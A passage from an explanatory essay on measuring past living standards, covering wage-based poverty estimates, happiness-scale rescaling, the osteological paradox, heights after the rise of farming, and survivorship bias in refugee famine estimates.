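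Sullivan and Hickel use a pattern that Allen found across countries to estimate poverty in a whole society from labourers' wages. Where labourers' welfare ratios are above 2, an average of 5% of people are below the basic-needs line, compared with 18% where ratios are between 1 and 2, and 36% where they are below 1. If the same relationship held in the past, even very low wages would imply a poverty rate far below 90%. But it may not have held, because a town labourer in a society of poor farmers could have been better off than most of his countrymen, and a peasant who owned enough land could have been better off than the labourer.

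### Yearly earnings in England

In *Unreal Wages?* (2019), Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf avoided having to assume how many days people worked each year by collecting the pay of English men on annual contracts between 1260 and 1850. They included the value of the food and lodging that many employers provided.

Comparing annual contracts with day wages can give an estimate of how many days casual labourers worked a year. If a man could earn 1,200 pence on an annual contract or 8 pence a day as a casual labourer, and workers could choose between the two, casual labourers presumably found about 150 days of work a year. If they had found 250, nobody would have accepted the annual contract.

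Humphries and Weisdorf conclude that the standard income series assume too many days of work in the Middle Ages and too few during industrialisation. The high day wages after the Black Death therefore exaggerate how much people earned in a year, and annual earnings began to grow about two centuries earlier than historians had thought. Part of that growth came from working more days, so people who earned more in a year weren't obviously better off than ancestors who earned enough in fewer days and had more time to rest.

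Comparing annual and casual contracts would understate the number of days casual labourers worked if some annual workers accepted lower pay in return for security. The annual earnings themselves don't depend on that calculation, but annual workers were often young and single, and a young farm servant's income is an imperfect guide to how a family lived.

### Did living standards fall after 1500?

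Sullivan and Hickel argue that extreme poverty was uncommon, and make the stronger claim that capitalism, which they date from the late 15th century, pushed wages below subsistence in every region they studied. In north-western Europe, wages did not pass their 15th-century level until the 1880s. In Mexico, labourers earned more than twice the cost of subsistence in the 18th century, but their wages then fell by about 70% before 1810. Sullivan and Hickel credit later progress to labour unions, socialist parties and anti-colonial movements.

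*Re-examining extreme poverty before and after the transition to capitalism, 1300s–1900s* (2024) agrees with them that a 90% poverty rate is unlikely, but disputes nearly everything they say about capitalism. Its main objection is the one raised earlier, that the Black Death had pushed 15th-century wages unusually high. It adds that wages rose even where peasant revolts had failed. In London, Antwerp and Amsterdam, where by this account capitalism was developing fastest, wages held up much better than in the rest of Europe.

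Evidence from outside Europe also weakens Sullivan and Hickel's argument. Unskilled labourers in Tokyo had welfare ratios below 1 throughout 1741–1865, and for most of that time Japan had very little contact with the West. These figures were in a dataset that Sullivan and Hickel used for China and India, but their study doesn't discuss Japan. In the Aztec Empire just before the Spanish conquest, an estimated 51% of people were below the subsistence line and another 43% were exactly on it. The Aztec figures are weak evidence, since a ratio of exactly 1 for so many people suggests that someone assigned a subsistence income to a whole class. The Japanese figures are stronger evidence, and they show that labourers could live in extreme poverty for more than a century without colonial rule.

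The Indian evidence fits Sullivan and Hickel's argument better. Labourers in northern and western India earned comfortably more than subsistence in the 17th century, and the critique accepts that Indian wages fell as European control expanded. In China, though, most of the decline came between 1730 and 1750, before the date when Sullivan and Hickel say European capitalism reached the country's border.

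Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to define "capitalism". Sullivan and Hickel include Spanish silver mines and Polish estates worked by serfs, so some terrible conditions count against capitalism by definition. The critique identifies capitalism by sustained growth in output per person, so we would expect living standards to have done better under it. Comparing eras doesn't require the term. Labourers in most of continental Europe could buy less per day's work in 1600 than in 1450, and Indian labourers could buy less in 1810 than in 1600. Neither fact tells us what ordinary life was like in the many places without wage records.

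### The World Bank's current line

The World Bank based its first international poverty line, published in the early 1990s, on the national poverty lines of 33 countries. The poorest countries' lines clustered around $1 a day in 1985 prices. The Bank has since updated the international line several times, and Roser and Hasell's *The Fight against Global Poverty* describes the $1.90 version as very low.

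In June 2025, the World Bank raised its international poverty line from $2.15 a day in 2017 prices to $3 in 2021 prices. Adjusting only for US inflation would have raised it to about $2.40. The rest of the increase mostly reflects higher national poverty lines in poor countries. The Bank estimated that 808 million people, or 9.9% of the world's population, would be below the new line in 2025.

The revision also raised the estimate for 2022 from 713 million people (9.0%) to 838 million (10.5%), although nobody had become poorer. The increase would have been about 100 million larger if a new Indian survey had not found higher consumption than the Bank had assumed. The new 9.9% is based on a $3 line and Moatsos's 79% for 1820 on a $1.90 line, so comparing them on a long-run chart requires recalculating both with the same line and the same edition of the data.

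A poverty rate also doesn't measure how far below the poverty line people are. Ravallion found that the share of people in extreme poverty fell sharply between 1981 and 2011, but the very poorest people in developing countries gained almost nothing.

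## Comparing happiness, and the trouble with memory

Wages and prices show whether a family could afford bread, but not how its members felt about their lives. Researchers began asking people about this on a national scale only in the 1940s. In *Life is Getting Better*, the sociologist Veenhoven (2009) found only eleven countries with survey series that had used the same question for 30 years or more: the United States from 1945, Japan from 1958 and nine western European countries from 1973.

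In 1959, the psychologist Hadley Cantril asked Americans to picture a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top (10) and the worst at the bottom (0). They said which step they were on and which they had been on five years earlier. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) combines Cantril's results with later surveys by the polling company Gallup. The table gives the averages for some of the years.

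| Year of survey | Step now | Step five years earlier, as people remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 6.58 | 5.89 |
| 1964 | 6.81 | 5.92 |
| 1976 | 6.67 | 5.66 |
| 1989 | 6.44 | 5.96 |
| 2005 | 6.67 | 6.26 |
| 2008 | 7.28 | 6.77 |

In every survey people thought their lives had improved, yet the average rating was almost the same in 2005 as in 1959. It rose by half a point to 7.18 in 2006, probably because Gallup had just moved the question to a different survey. Output per person almost tripled between 1959 and 2008.

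Richer people report being happier than poorer people, and people in richer countries report being happier than people in poorer ones. But when a country grows richer over decades, its people often don't report becoming happier. The economist Richard Easterlin noticed this pattern in 1974, and it is called the *Easterlin paradox*.

Critics such as Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers doubt the paradox exists. In Japan, the wording of the survey question changed several times, and satisfaction rose with income within each period of consistent wording. In the US, much of the growth went to people who were already rich, so the typical household had less reason to feel better. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor reply that critics often use periods of about ten years, in which an economic boom can look like a lasting trend. That objection is fair for some of the evidence, but the Japanese series covers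 half a century. Veenhoven also finds that happiness rose in the nine European countries. The evidence therefore supports the paradox better for the US than as a general law.

### What a 7 out of 10 means

The ladder has no fixed units. If people judge their lives against the best and worst lives they can imagine, the meaning of a 7 changes whenever those imagined lives change. Prati and Senik describe this with a simple formula:

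score = (*h* − *k*) / *d*

Here *h* is how satisfied a person really is, measured on the scale people used in the first year. *k* is how far the bottom of the scale has risen since then, and *d* is the size of a step compared with a step in the first year. The examples below are invented.

| Change between 1960 and 2025 | *k* | *d* | A 7 in 2025, on the 1960 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 7 |
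| The best imaginable life rises from 10 to 15 | 0 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Both ends rise by 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Only the worst imaginable life rises, from 0 to 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 7.9 |

Economists call such changes *rescaling*. The rival explanation for flat scores is the *hedonic treadmill*, the idea that people want more as they get more, and so end up no more satisfied. Suppose a woman's income doubles and she still answers 7. She may feel no better than before (the treadmill), or feel better but be judging by a stricter standard (rescaling). Both would produce the same answer, and Prati and Senik accept that nobody has managed to tell them apart.

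Comparisons with the distant past have the same difficulty. If a medieval farmer had called himself satisfied, his low expectations might have made him content, or they might only have made him generous with the word. (The first possibility raises the problem of adaptive preferences.)

The steps on the scale may also differ in size. Fabian and colleagues (2024) describe the objection that nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. Suppose everyone in one era answers 5, while in another era half the people answer 3 and half answer 7. The average answer is the same, but if the steps above 5 are larger than the steps below it, people in the second era are happier on average.

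This problem looks manageable. In experiments, Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the unmeasurable?* found that the steps between points on people's scales are only slightly unequal. It also recalculated over 40,000 published estimates and found that the direction of an effect usually held, but the relative sizes of effects often did not. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, found that people with lower scores were more likely to later leave their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods, and that the relationship was nearly linear. The answers therefore contain real information about people living at the same time, but these findings don't establish whether the scale stays the same for decades.

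### Tests of whether people rescale

Prati and Senik try to detect rescaling by comparing how people rated their lives at the time with how people remembered them later. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964, a new sample rated their lives of five years earlier at 5.92, which is 0.66 lower. Faulty memory could explain part of that gap, so Prati and Senik had about 1,600 Americans rate their lives twice, two weeks apart, and recall their first rating when giving the second. People remembered it as 0.12 too low. Subtracting this from 0.66 leaves 0.54, which Prati and Senik attribute to a change in the scale.

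They repeated the calculation for each five-year period up to 2004–2008 and added up the changes. If the whole scale shifted upwards, Americans' satisfaction roughly doubled between 1959 and 2008. If the bottom stayed fixed and the steps grew, satisfaction rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, or 17.2 on the 1959 scale.

These results depend heavily on the figure of 0.12. Prati and Senik assume that people misremember their lives of five years ago by the same average amount as their lives of two weeks ago. They checked this by asking 557 people in Britain to recall their incomes from one and two years earlier, and the average error was about the same for both. But people can look up or work out their past income, and the check went back only two years, not five. If memories of five years ago are 0.6 points too low, each of the nine links in the chain shrinks by 0.48, and the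 total upward shift falls from about 5.6 points to just over 1.

Prati and Senik's earlier work shows that the interpretation is open. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022) compared current and recalled satisfaction for more than 60,000 adults in four countries and treated the mismatch as biased memory. Happy people remembered more improvement than they had reported, while unhappy people exaggerated how much their lives had got worse. In a German survey, Prati and Senik also showed people nine pictures of possible paths, such as flat or rising and then falling, and asked which one matched their own past satisfaction. The choices fitted the scores people had given over the years very well, which *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, an online discussion, treats as evidence that scales are stable. But the pictures show only rough shapes, so a slow change in the scale could have gone unnoticed.

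Rescaling is a more intuitive explanation in a crisis, when war or lockdown may lower people's idea of a good life. Ukrainians rated their lives about the same on average in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But when Gallup asked in 2023 about life five years earlier, people remembered it as much better, and Prati and Senik estimate that satisfaction had fallen by almost two steps. In France, people's answers at the time made 2020 one of the happiest years on record, but the recalled scores suggest a fall. War and lockdown may also have made earlier years look better in hindsight, and the two Ukrainian surveys interviewed different people, the second after millions had left the country.

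Prati and Senik also present evidence that their corrected measure fits people's lives better than the raw scores do. Among 990 people in Britain, changes in the corrected measure had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.60 with people's own judgement of whether they were more satisfied than a year before, compared with 0.34 for changes in the raw scores. But the corrected measure uses what people remember in the same interview as that judgement, so the two would agree closely even if both came from the same mistaken memory.

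Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, does not rely on memory. If each step on the scale now covers a larger change in happiness, an equally painful event should lower people's scores by fewer steps than it used to. Harrison tested this with about 650,000 answers from a German survey that interviewed the same people every year between 1991 and 2022. The average effect of five life events fell by about 35%. If the events hurt or pleased people as much as before, a score of about 7.4 in recent years is equivalent to 7.4 / 0.65, or about 11, on the scale of the early 1990s.

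The results for individual events were mixed. Losing a job lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 points in the earlier years and 0.3 in the later ones, and the effect of moving in with a partner also shrank. The effect of separation barely changed, and the death of a partner appeared to hurt about 17% more, although the margin of error runs from 37% less to 72% more. This pattern fits the theory poorly, because a stretched scale should shrink every effect. Unemployment may instead have become easier to bear. Harrison allowed for local unemployment rates, but not for everything that could soften the loss of a job. The death of a partner is the best test of the five events because its meaning has probably changed least, and it doesn't clearly support rescaling.

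Harrison tried another test in *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*. If people had become happier but stricter in their ratings, Harrison reasoned, low scores should have become a weaker predictor of leaving a job, ending a relationship or going into hospital, but they had not. A reader objected that stretching of the scale could make the link stronger. If each unit of real satisfaction cuts the chance of divorce by one percentage point, and a step on the scale grows from one unit to two, each step then cuts the chance by two points. Harrison agreed that the result was only weak evidence against an upward shift, and no evidence against stretching.

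When Prati and Senik asked Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed over the previous five years, 42% said it was higher, 20% said it was lower and 38% saw no change. Some rescaling therefore seems likely, but its size is unknown. Flat scores are weak evidence that Americans gained nothing after 1959, but Prati and Senik also warn against concluding that happiness more than doubled.

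### Happiness before surveys

In *Historical Analysis of National Subjective Wellbeing Using Millions of Digitized Books*, Hills, Proto and Sgroi (2015) tried to measure wellbeing as far back as 1820 from the words people published. The principle, according to Economics Observatory's *How has national wellbeing evolved over time?*, is that people's choice of words reveals their mood. In an extended version from 2019, they and a fourth author used lists of words that volunteers had rated by how good or bad each one made them feel. From a collection of over 8 million books, they calculated the average rating of the words in each year's books in Britain, the US, Germany and Italy.

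The index falls during the world wars and the American Civil War. From 1973 onwards, its correlation with surveys in the three European countries is 0.53 once differences between countries are removed, so it accounts for a little over a quarter of the remaining variation in reported satisfaction. That is respectable for a measure built from books, and more than output per person accounts for.

Over two centuries, however, books changed for reasons unrelated to mood. Publishers sold mainly to a wealthy elite in 1820 and later to the general public. Novelists turned to realism and wrote about slums. Words changed meaning, but the ratings come from modern readers. In Germany, Nazi censors kept gloomy accounts of the regime out of books, which probably makes the early 1940s look too happy. Hills and colleagues adjust for changes that affected all the countries in the same year, or for a steady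 trend in each country. These adjustments help isolate the effect of a war, but they would also remove a real, gradual rise in happiness. The index has no clear upward trend, and Hills and colleagues advise caution about long-term comparisons.

Veenhoven draws on anthropology to argue that farming societies were worse to live in than either the hunter-gatherer societies before them or the industrial ones after. Hunter-gatherers could leave a band whose members mistreated them, whereas farmers depended on their land and families, which made it easier for warriors to exploit them. Judging by their skeletons, farmers were also less well nourished and had more disease. Since people in today's freer and healthier countries report being happier, Veenhoven infers that farmers were probably less happy too.

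The last step is the weakest. Freedom and health correlate with happiness across modern countries, but those countries also differ in wealth, peace and much else, and nobody has checked that the relationship held among Bronze Age farmers. Veenhoven cites a study in which Maasai herders were about as happy as people in modern Western societies, while Amish farmers were much less happy. This fits the theory, but the Amish are a single group living in the modern US. Veenhoven concedes that we will probably never know how happy people in the past were.

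A more secure part of the argument uses *happy life years*, which Veenhoven calculates by multiplying life expectancy by average happiness on a scale from 0 to 1. A country with a life expectancy of 60 and an average score of 5 out of 10 has 30 happy life years. Veenhoven assumes that people in early societies lived 45 years on average, so they could have had at most 45 happy life years, even if they were all perfectly happy. The most modern countries have 50 to 60. With a life expectancy of 34, as in Sweden in the 1750s, the maximum is 34. This comparison doesn't require knowing how people felt in the past, but it shows only that people now have more happy years in total. A typical year in 1750 could still have been as happy as one today.

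### How people remember other people

Americans tend to remember their own past as worse than they said it was at the time, but society's past as better than it was. Veenhoven notes that the share who agreed that the average man's lot was getting worse rose from about 55% in the 1970s to 70% in the early 1990s, although most people thought their own lives had improved.

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, studied this for everyday morality, such as honesty and kindness. They collected 177 questions that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people were becoming more or less moral. A majority saw a decline on 84% of them, and the proportion who saw one stayed about the same throughout the 70 years. Majorities also saw a decline on 86% of the questions asked in 59 other countries.

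They then looked at 107 survey questions about behaviour at the time, which over four million Americans had answered between 1965 and 2020. The answers hardly changed, and the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation. Rescaling could hide a decline if people had lowered their standard for "honest", but most of the questions were about specific events, such as being mugged or letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, whose meaning is unlikely to change much.

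Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers and forget bad events faster than good ones. This would make the past look better than the present, but only when people judge strangers and only within living memory. Two further experiments fitted this explanation. Participants thought that people they had known since 2005 had become kinder. On a seven-point scale, they rated people in general at 4.27 in 2021, 5.13 in the year of their own birth and 5.14 twenty years before that, as if the decline had begun when they were born. Mastroianni and Gilbert repeated one of their basic experiments twice and got the same result, but they don't claim to have proved what causes the illusion.

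People's standards can also shift while they are making judgements. David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers hundreds of dots, from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even after the researchers warned them and paid them to be consistent. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Similarly, Sean Devine and colleagues (2022) found that as thin bodies became more common, young women called more of the other bodies overweight. Wanyi Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that the effect reversed when people learned after each answer whether they had been right.

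Nobody gets such feedback when judging an era. If serious hunger becomes rare, people may start to use the word "hardship" for milder troubles and conclude that hardship is as common as ever. The experiments lasted minutes rather than generations, so they can't show how far this happens in history. But they are a good reason to count specific things, such as days without food, instead of asking whether times are hard.

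### What surveys and diaries can add

Historians cannot compare a happiness score for 1750 with one for today, but modern surveys can still help them decide which conditions matter most by showing how much each one affects people now. This works best for experiences that have changed little, such as the death of a partner, but badly for unemployment, which meant something very different before benefits existed.

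Diaries are the closest substitute for a survey, because people wrote them at the time. Ralph Josselin, a clergyman in 17th-century Essex, wrote with great tenderness about his daughter Mary, who died in 1650 at the age of eight. He had grieved much less for a son who died at ten days old, and explained that the family had not yet grown so attached to him. His diary is enough to refute the claim that parents of the time were indifferent to their children's deaths. It also suggests that historians shouldn't assume every death in a burial register caused the same grief.

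Even a large number of such diaries can't provide an average, because most people left none. Diarists' habits also affected what they recorded. Some wrote mainly when they were troubled, and Josselin wrote partly to examine his conscience before God. Memoirists wrote decades later, knowing how things had turned out. A memoir is good evidence that a family shared one bed or that a child left school at nine, but much weaker evidence that people were happier then.

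## Correcting for what survives in the record

We can read Ralph Josselin's diary because he could write and because somebody kept it. Most parents who lost a child in 17th-century Essex left no account of it. Skeletons, army records and interviews may also come from people who differ from everyone else. *Survivorship bias* is the selection effect in which we observe only the people, things or records that lasted. It can make an era look better or worse than it was, so historians have to work out which before they can correct for it.

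### The osteological paradox

Long illness or poor food in childhood can leave marks on the skeleton, such as pitted bone, which archaeologists call *lesions*. In 1992, the anthropologist James Wood and three colleagues argued in "The Osteological Paradox" that a cemetery full of lesions could be evidence of a healthy village, even though it looks like evidence of an unhealthy one. Lesions take weeks, months or years to form, so someone who dies quickly has none.

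Suppose a disease strikes 50 of the 100 people in each of two villages.

| | Milder disease | Deadlier disease |
|---|---|---|
| People who fall ill | 50 | 50 |
| Die before lesions form | 0 | 40 |
| Live long enough to form lesions | 50 | 10 |
| Share of all skeletons with lesions | 50% | 10% |

An archaeologist who counted only lesions would conclude that the second village was much healthier, although the disease killed 40 people there before lesions could form. *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person without lesions may have been unusually resilient or unusually frail, or may never have had the disease.

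A different problem makes the past look sicker than it was. The skeletons of ten-year-olds come from children who died at ten, who were probably less healthy than the ten-year-olds who lived. Suppose 100 of 1,000 living ten-year-olds have lesions. If 10% of those children die within a year, compared with 1% of the rest, the cemetery gains 10 skeletons with lesions and 9 without. More than half of the ten-year-olds in the cemetery then have lesions, although only a tenth of the living children did. Wood and colleagues called this *selective mortality*.

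They also warned that ages at death depend on birth rates. In the earlier example, where 40% of people died at about 2 and the rest at about 55, the average age at death is 34 only if the population stays the same size. If it grows by 1% a year, the generation now reaching 55 was only about three-fifths as large at birth as the one now reaching 2, so young children make up more of the dead. The average age at death falls to 27, although the chance of reaching 55 has not changed.

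Some archaeologists thought Wood and colleagues had exaggerated these problems. Alan Goodman called the paradox an oversimplification in 1993 and argued that researchers could overcome it by combining several kinds of evidence, including ages at death. In the example, if the disease strikes in childhood, the deadlier village's cemetery contains 40 children without lesions, which should make an archaeologist doubt that the lack of lesions means good health. This is a good reply, but a fast-growing village also buries many children, so the archaeologist also needs evidence of whether the population was growing.

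Mark Cohen replied in 1994 that selective mortality and hidden differences in frailty are real but have only a small effect on cemetery samples. Wissler (2021), in *Engaging the Osteological Paradox*, tested for selective mortality in 424 skeletons from a documented American collection, some from people who died during the 1918 influenza pandemic. Healthy people made up a larger share of the dead during the pandemic than before it, but frail people were more likely to die in both periods. The strength of selection therefore varied even within one city over a few years, which makes it risky to compare a cemetery from an epidemic with one from ordinary times.

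### What a lesion means

In 2015, Sharon DeWitte and Christopher Stojanowski reviewed how archaeologists had responded to the paradox. One of their criticisms, which McFadden and colleagues repeat, is that researchers sometimes bring it up only to explain a surprising result. Researchers mention it much less often when the lesions fit their expectations, so expected results get less scrutiny.

One improvement is to separate active lesions from healed ones. DeWitte did this with skeletons from medieval London and found that people with active lesions tended to die younger than their peers, while people with healed lesions tended to live longer. A researcher who counted both together could have found no link with survival.

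The ages included in a sample also affect the results. *A paleoepidemiological approach to the osteological paradox*, by McFadden and Oxenham, examines *cribra orbitalia*, small holes in the roof of the eye socket that form in childhood, most likely because of anaemia, and can remain visible for decades. In 37 samples from Europe and the Americas, people with the lesion had died younger on average than people without it. When McFadden and Oxenham excluded everyone who had died before the age of 15, the link with earlier death disappeared or reversed in 21 of the 37 samples.

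To see how this can happen, suppose a cemetery holds 100 people. Twenty died at age 5, and half of them had the lesion. The other 80 died at age 50, and a fifth of them had it.

| | With the lesion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Children who died at 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Adults who died at 50 | 16 | 64 |
| Average age at death, everyone | 33 | 44 |
| Average age at death, adults only | 50 | 50 |

The lesion seems to shorten life by 11 years, yet adults who had it lived as long as adults without it. A historian would be wrong to treat the 11-year difference as evidence of lasting damage, although the lesion would still be a sign of danger in childhood.

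In nearly all of the 21 samples where the link "disappeared", it had only stopped being statistically significant. Excluding children makes a sample smaller, and a real effect can easily go undetected in a smaller sample. In the other 16 samples, adults with the lesion had still died younger.

Studying living people avoids some of these difficulties. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025) reports on skull scans of 375 Tsimane adults in the Bolivian Amazon, nearly all aged 40 or over. Of these adults, 23 had cribra orbitalia. Those with the lesion had fewer of several kinds of immune cell, including about 31% fewer B cells, which make antibodies. They were no more likely to be anaemic as adults, so archaeologists shouldn't use the lesion to diagnose anaemia in adult skeletons.

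The immune results come from only seven people with the lesion, because just 196 participants had taken the relevant blood test. The odds of having the lesion roughly halved with each extra decade of age, perhaps because people with the lesion died sooner or because some lesions healed completely. Anderson and colleagues note that their sample has survivorship bias. Nearly a quarter of Tsimane die in childhood, and the study includes only people who reached about 40, so the results probably understate the harm.

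Other researchers combine many signs of poor health into one score. The skeletal frailty index adds up 13 signs, but a later study found a raised risk of death among adults with the lowest scores as well as those with the highest. Newer indexes include only the signs that predict early death at a particular site. This makes them better for studying one cemetery but worse for comparing eras, because the same score may mean different things at different sites.

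McFadden and colleagues put more hope in computer simulations. A researcher invents a population, sets how often people fall ill, how quickly lesions form and how many of the sick die, and then examines the resulting cemetery. Running the model thousands of times with different settings shows how many histories could have produced the same skeletons. The model can test only the histories researchers think to include, but it could show which hidden differences are large enough to matter.

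### Did farming damage health?

Many archaeologists think that people's health got worse when they took up farming, beginning around 10,000 BCE. Several studies have found more signs of poor nutrition and infection in farmers' skeletons than in foragers', according to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*. Under the osteological paradox, this difference could instead mean that sick farmers lived long enough to form lesions, while sick foragers died before they could.

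If 20% of foragers and 40% of farmers have lesions, and disease struck half of each group, then 30 of every 100 foragers but only 10 of every 100 farmers must have died of disease before lesions formed. That threefold difference is large enough that other evidence might reveal it. But the lesion rates would be the same if farming did make people sicker. Disease could have struck 25% of foragers and 50% of farmers, with 80% of the sick in both groups living long enough to form lesions.

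Adult height provides separate evidence, because childhood illness and hunger slow growth. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review in which 14 analyses found that height fell around the start of farming in parts of Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In some regions, however, height stayed the same or rose, and in others it rose slightly before a long decline. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth among early farmers, followed by a gradual recovery over 6,000 years.

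Those 407 people had all survived childhood, which can distort a comparison of heights. Suppose 80 of 100 children would grow to 168 cm and 20 badly fed children would grow to 158 cm. If all of them survive, the average adult height is 166 cm. If 15 of the badly fed children die, the average is 167.4 cm. These deaths raise the average without making anyone taller, so foragers could have been taller than farmers partly because more of their weaker children died.

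Selective child mortality probably raises the average height of survivors only slightly. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 6.5 cm and 40% of children die, the survivors would average 4.2 cm more than the whole group only if death took exactly the shortest 40%. Real deaths are far less selective. If the correlation between a child's resistance to disease and eventual height were 0.3, the increase would be about 1.3 cm. Raising child mortality to 50% would add only another 0.3 cm, so a comparison between societies with these two rates would be biased by only that amount. Hunger and disease also stunt many of the children who survive, which would offset some or all of the increase.

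Genes are a more serious rival explanation, at least in Europe, where most early farmers descended from Anatolian migrants. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimated height from ancient DNA and found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall, and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. Average height could therefore have fallen because the population changed, even if diets did not get worse.

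In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the skeletal heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their genes predicted. Early farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than expected, relative to earlier foragers. After a further adjustment for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm and was no longer statistically significant. Genes seem to explain part of the difference but probably not all of it.

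Even a real decline in growth doesn't prove that farmers died younger. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that early Mediterranean farmers had smaller bodies at a time when the population was growing. One possible reason is that women had children closer together and put more energy into reproduction and less into growth. More disease in childhood could also have diverted energy from growth to the immune system.

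The evidence supports the claim that early farmers in much of Europe grew less well than the foragers before them. It is less certain that they were also sicker, and even less certain that they lived shorter lives. When a population grows, children make up a larger share of its burials even if death rates stay the same.

### Soldiers and prisoners

For the 18th and 19th centuries, historians can use heights that army recruiters and prison clerks recorded. These records suggest that men in Britain and the United States became shorter for part of the early industrial period, even though average incomes rose. In 2017, the economists Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argued that changes in who joined the army or went to prison could have produced the decline in recorded heights.

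Taller men tend to earn more, so a better civilian job market may draw them away from the army before it draws shorter men. Suppose half of all men are 165 cm tall and the other half are 173 cm.

| Civilian pay | Short men who enlist | Tall men who enlist | Average height of recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 169.0 cm |
| Higher | 8% | 4% | 167.7 cm |

The recruits become 1.3 cm shorter because the country has become richer. Recruiting rules can also change the average height of recruits. An army that turns away short men will have unusually tall soldiers, and their average height will fall if the army relaxes the rule during a war.

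Bodenhorn and colleagues proposed a test based on the fact that adults stop growing. Among fully grown men born in 1830, those who enlisted in 1855 should be as tall on average as those who enlisted in 1860. If they aren't, the army was attracting different kinds of men in the two years. Bodenhorn and colleagues found such differences in many of the samples historians had relied on.

John Komlos and Brian A'Hearn defended the finding that American heights had declined in 2019. Komlos had earlier found shrinking heights among cadets at West Point, the US military academy, who came from very different backgrounds from ordinary recruits. Also in 2019, Ariell Zimran tried to correct the American figures for who enlisted, and found that selection had affected them but that heights had still fallen.

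The test can detect selection in a sample, but it doesn't show how large the error is or that the decline was false. Zimran's correction makes a real decline in the US more likely than not. For Britain, where much of the evidence also comes from volunteers and convicts, a fall of only a centimetre or so could come entirely from changes in who was measured. The best check is data from a country that measured nearly every young man for conscription, because men with good job prospects were measured too.

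### Foragers as a sample of the past

Researchers often use recent foragers to learn about prehistoric ones. But by the 20th century, farmers and herders had taken most of the best land, and many of the remaining foragers lived in deserts or dense forests. Relying on these groups probably makes prehistoric foragers look hungrier than they were. Men averaged under 5 feet 3 inches (160 cm) in six of the seven recent forager societies for which Karnofsky gives heights. Limited archaeological evidence suggests that prehistoric foragers were a bit taller, though genes could explain some of the difference.

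Metal tools or governments that suppressed raids could also make recent foragers look better off. As with death rates, the result also depends on the group chosen. Karnofsky gives 42 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year for the !Kung of southern Africa and, in Australia, 160 for the Tiwi and 330 for the Murngin. Estimates for the world today range from 7 to 35. Someone who knew only about the !Kung might conclude that forager life was slightly more violent than life now, but the Murngin rate is at least nine times today's.

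The best-known claim about foragers is that they had plenty of leisure. At a conference in 1966, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called them the "original affluent society", partly because the !Kung (also called the Ju/'hoansi) seemed to work only 12 to 19 hours a week. Critics, including the anthropologist David Kaplan in 2000, objected that this figure counted only time spent finding food in the bush and left out preparing the food, making tools, fetching water and firewood, and looking after children. With these included, the !Kung worked well over 40 hours a week.

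Sahlins's Australian evidence was weaker still. Some of it came from an experiment in which nine adults with no dependants foraged for a few days. They had little reason to collect much food. Among the Ache of Paraguay, researchers recorded a working week of nearly 70 hours.

The critics are right about the 12 to 19 hours, but comparing "well over 40" with a modern 40-hour job would be unfair in the other direction, since the 40 hours leave out cooking, shopping and childcare. A fair comparison needs to count the same tasks for both. Comparing people within one society is easier. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, who forage and farm, those who spend more time farming have less sedentary leisure. This fits the weaker claim that farming reduced leisure, although the Agta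 who farm most may also differ from the others in other ways.

Recent foragers may also make earlier ones seem more equal than they were. Karnofsky quotes the anthropologist Robert Kelly, who notes that archaeologists keep finding evidence of unequal forager societies, most of which lived at high densities and stored food on a large scale. Land that could support such societies also attracted farmers, so anthropologists who rely on foragers in deserts are likely to underestimate how common these societies were.

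### Interviews with refugees

The North Korean famine of the 1990s shows how badly a selected sample can mislead, even if nobody in it lies or misremembers. Interviews with refugees led to an estimate of 3.5 million deaths, while researchers using two censuses found 240,000 to 420,000.

Suppose a tenth of North Korea's roughly 22 million people lived in areas where the famine killed 15% of the population, and it killed 0.5% everywhere else. The true toll would be about 430,000. If every refugee came from the worst areas and gave an accurate account, a researcher who applied the death rate they reported to the whole country would estimate 3.3 million deaths.

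Interviews can also miss deaths, since nobody was left to report them when a whole family died. But such losses would have to be very common to cancel out an eightfold exaggeration. Two relatives could also report the same death, which would raise the estimate.

The censuses covered the whole country, but North Korea's government had reasons to hide deaths, and its own unofficial estimate was 220,000. Our World in Data notes that the census study makes this figure somewhat more credible. That support is limited because the same government ran the censuses, although it would be difficult to falsify two censuses 15 years apart without leaving inconsistencies between age groups. In 2001, other demographers suggested a toll of 600,000 to 1 million, and they later favoured the lower end of that range. A toll of several hundred thousand is therefore much more plausible than one of several million.

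### Whose words and which buildings last

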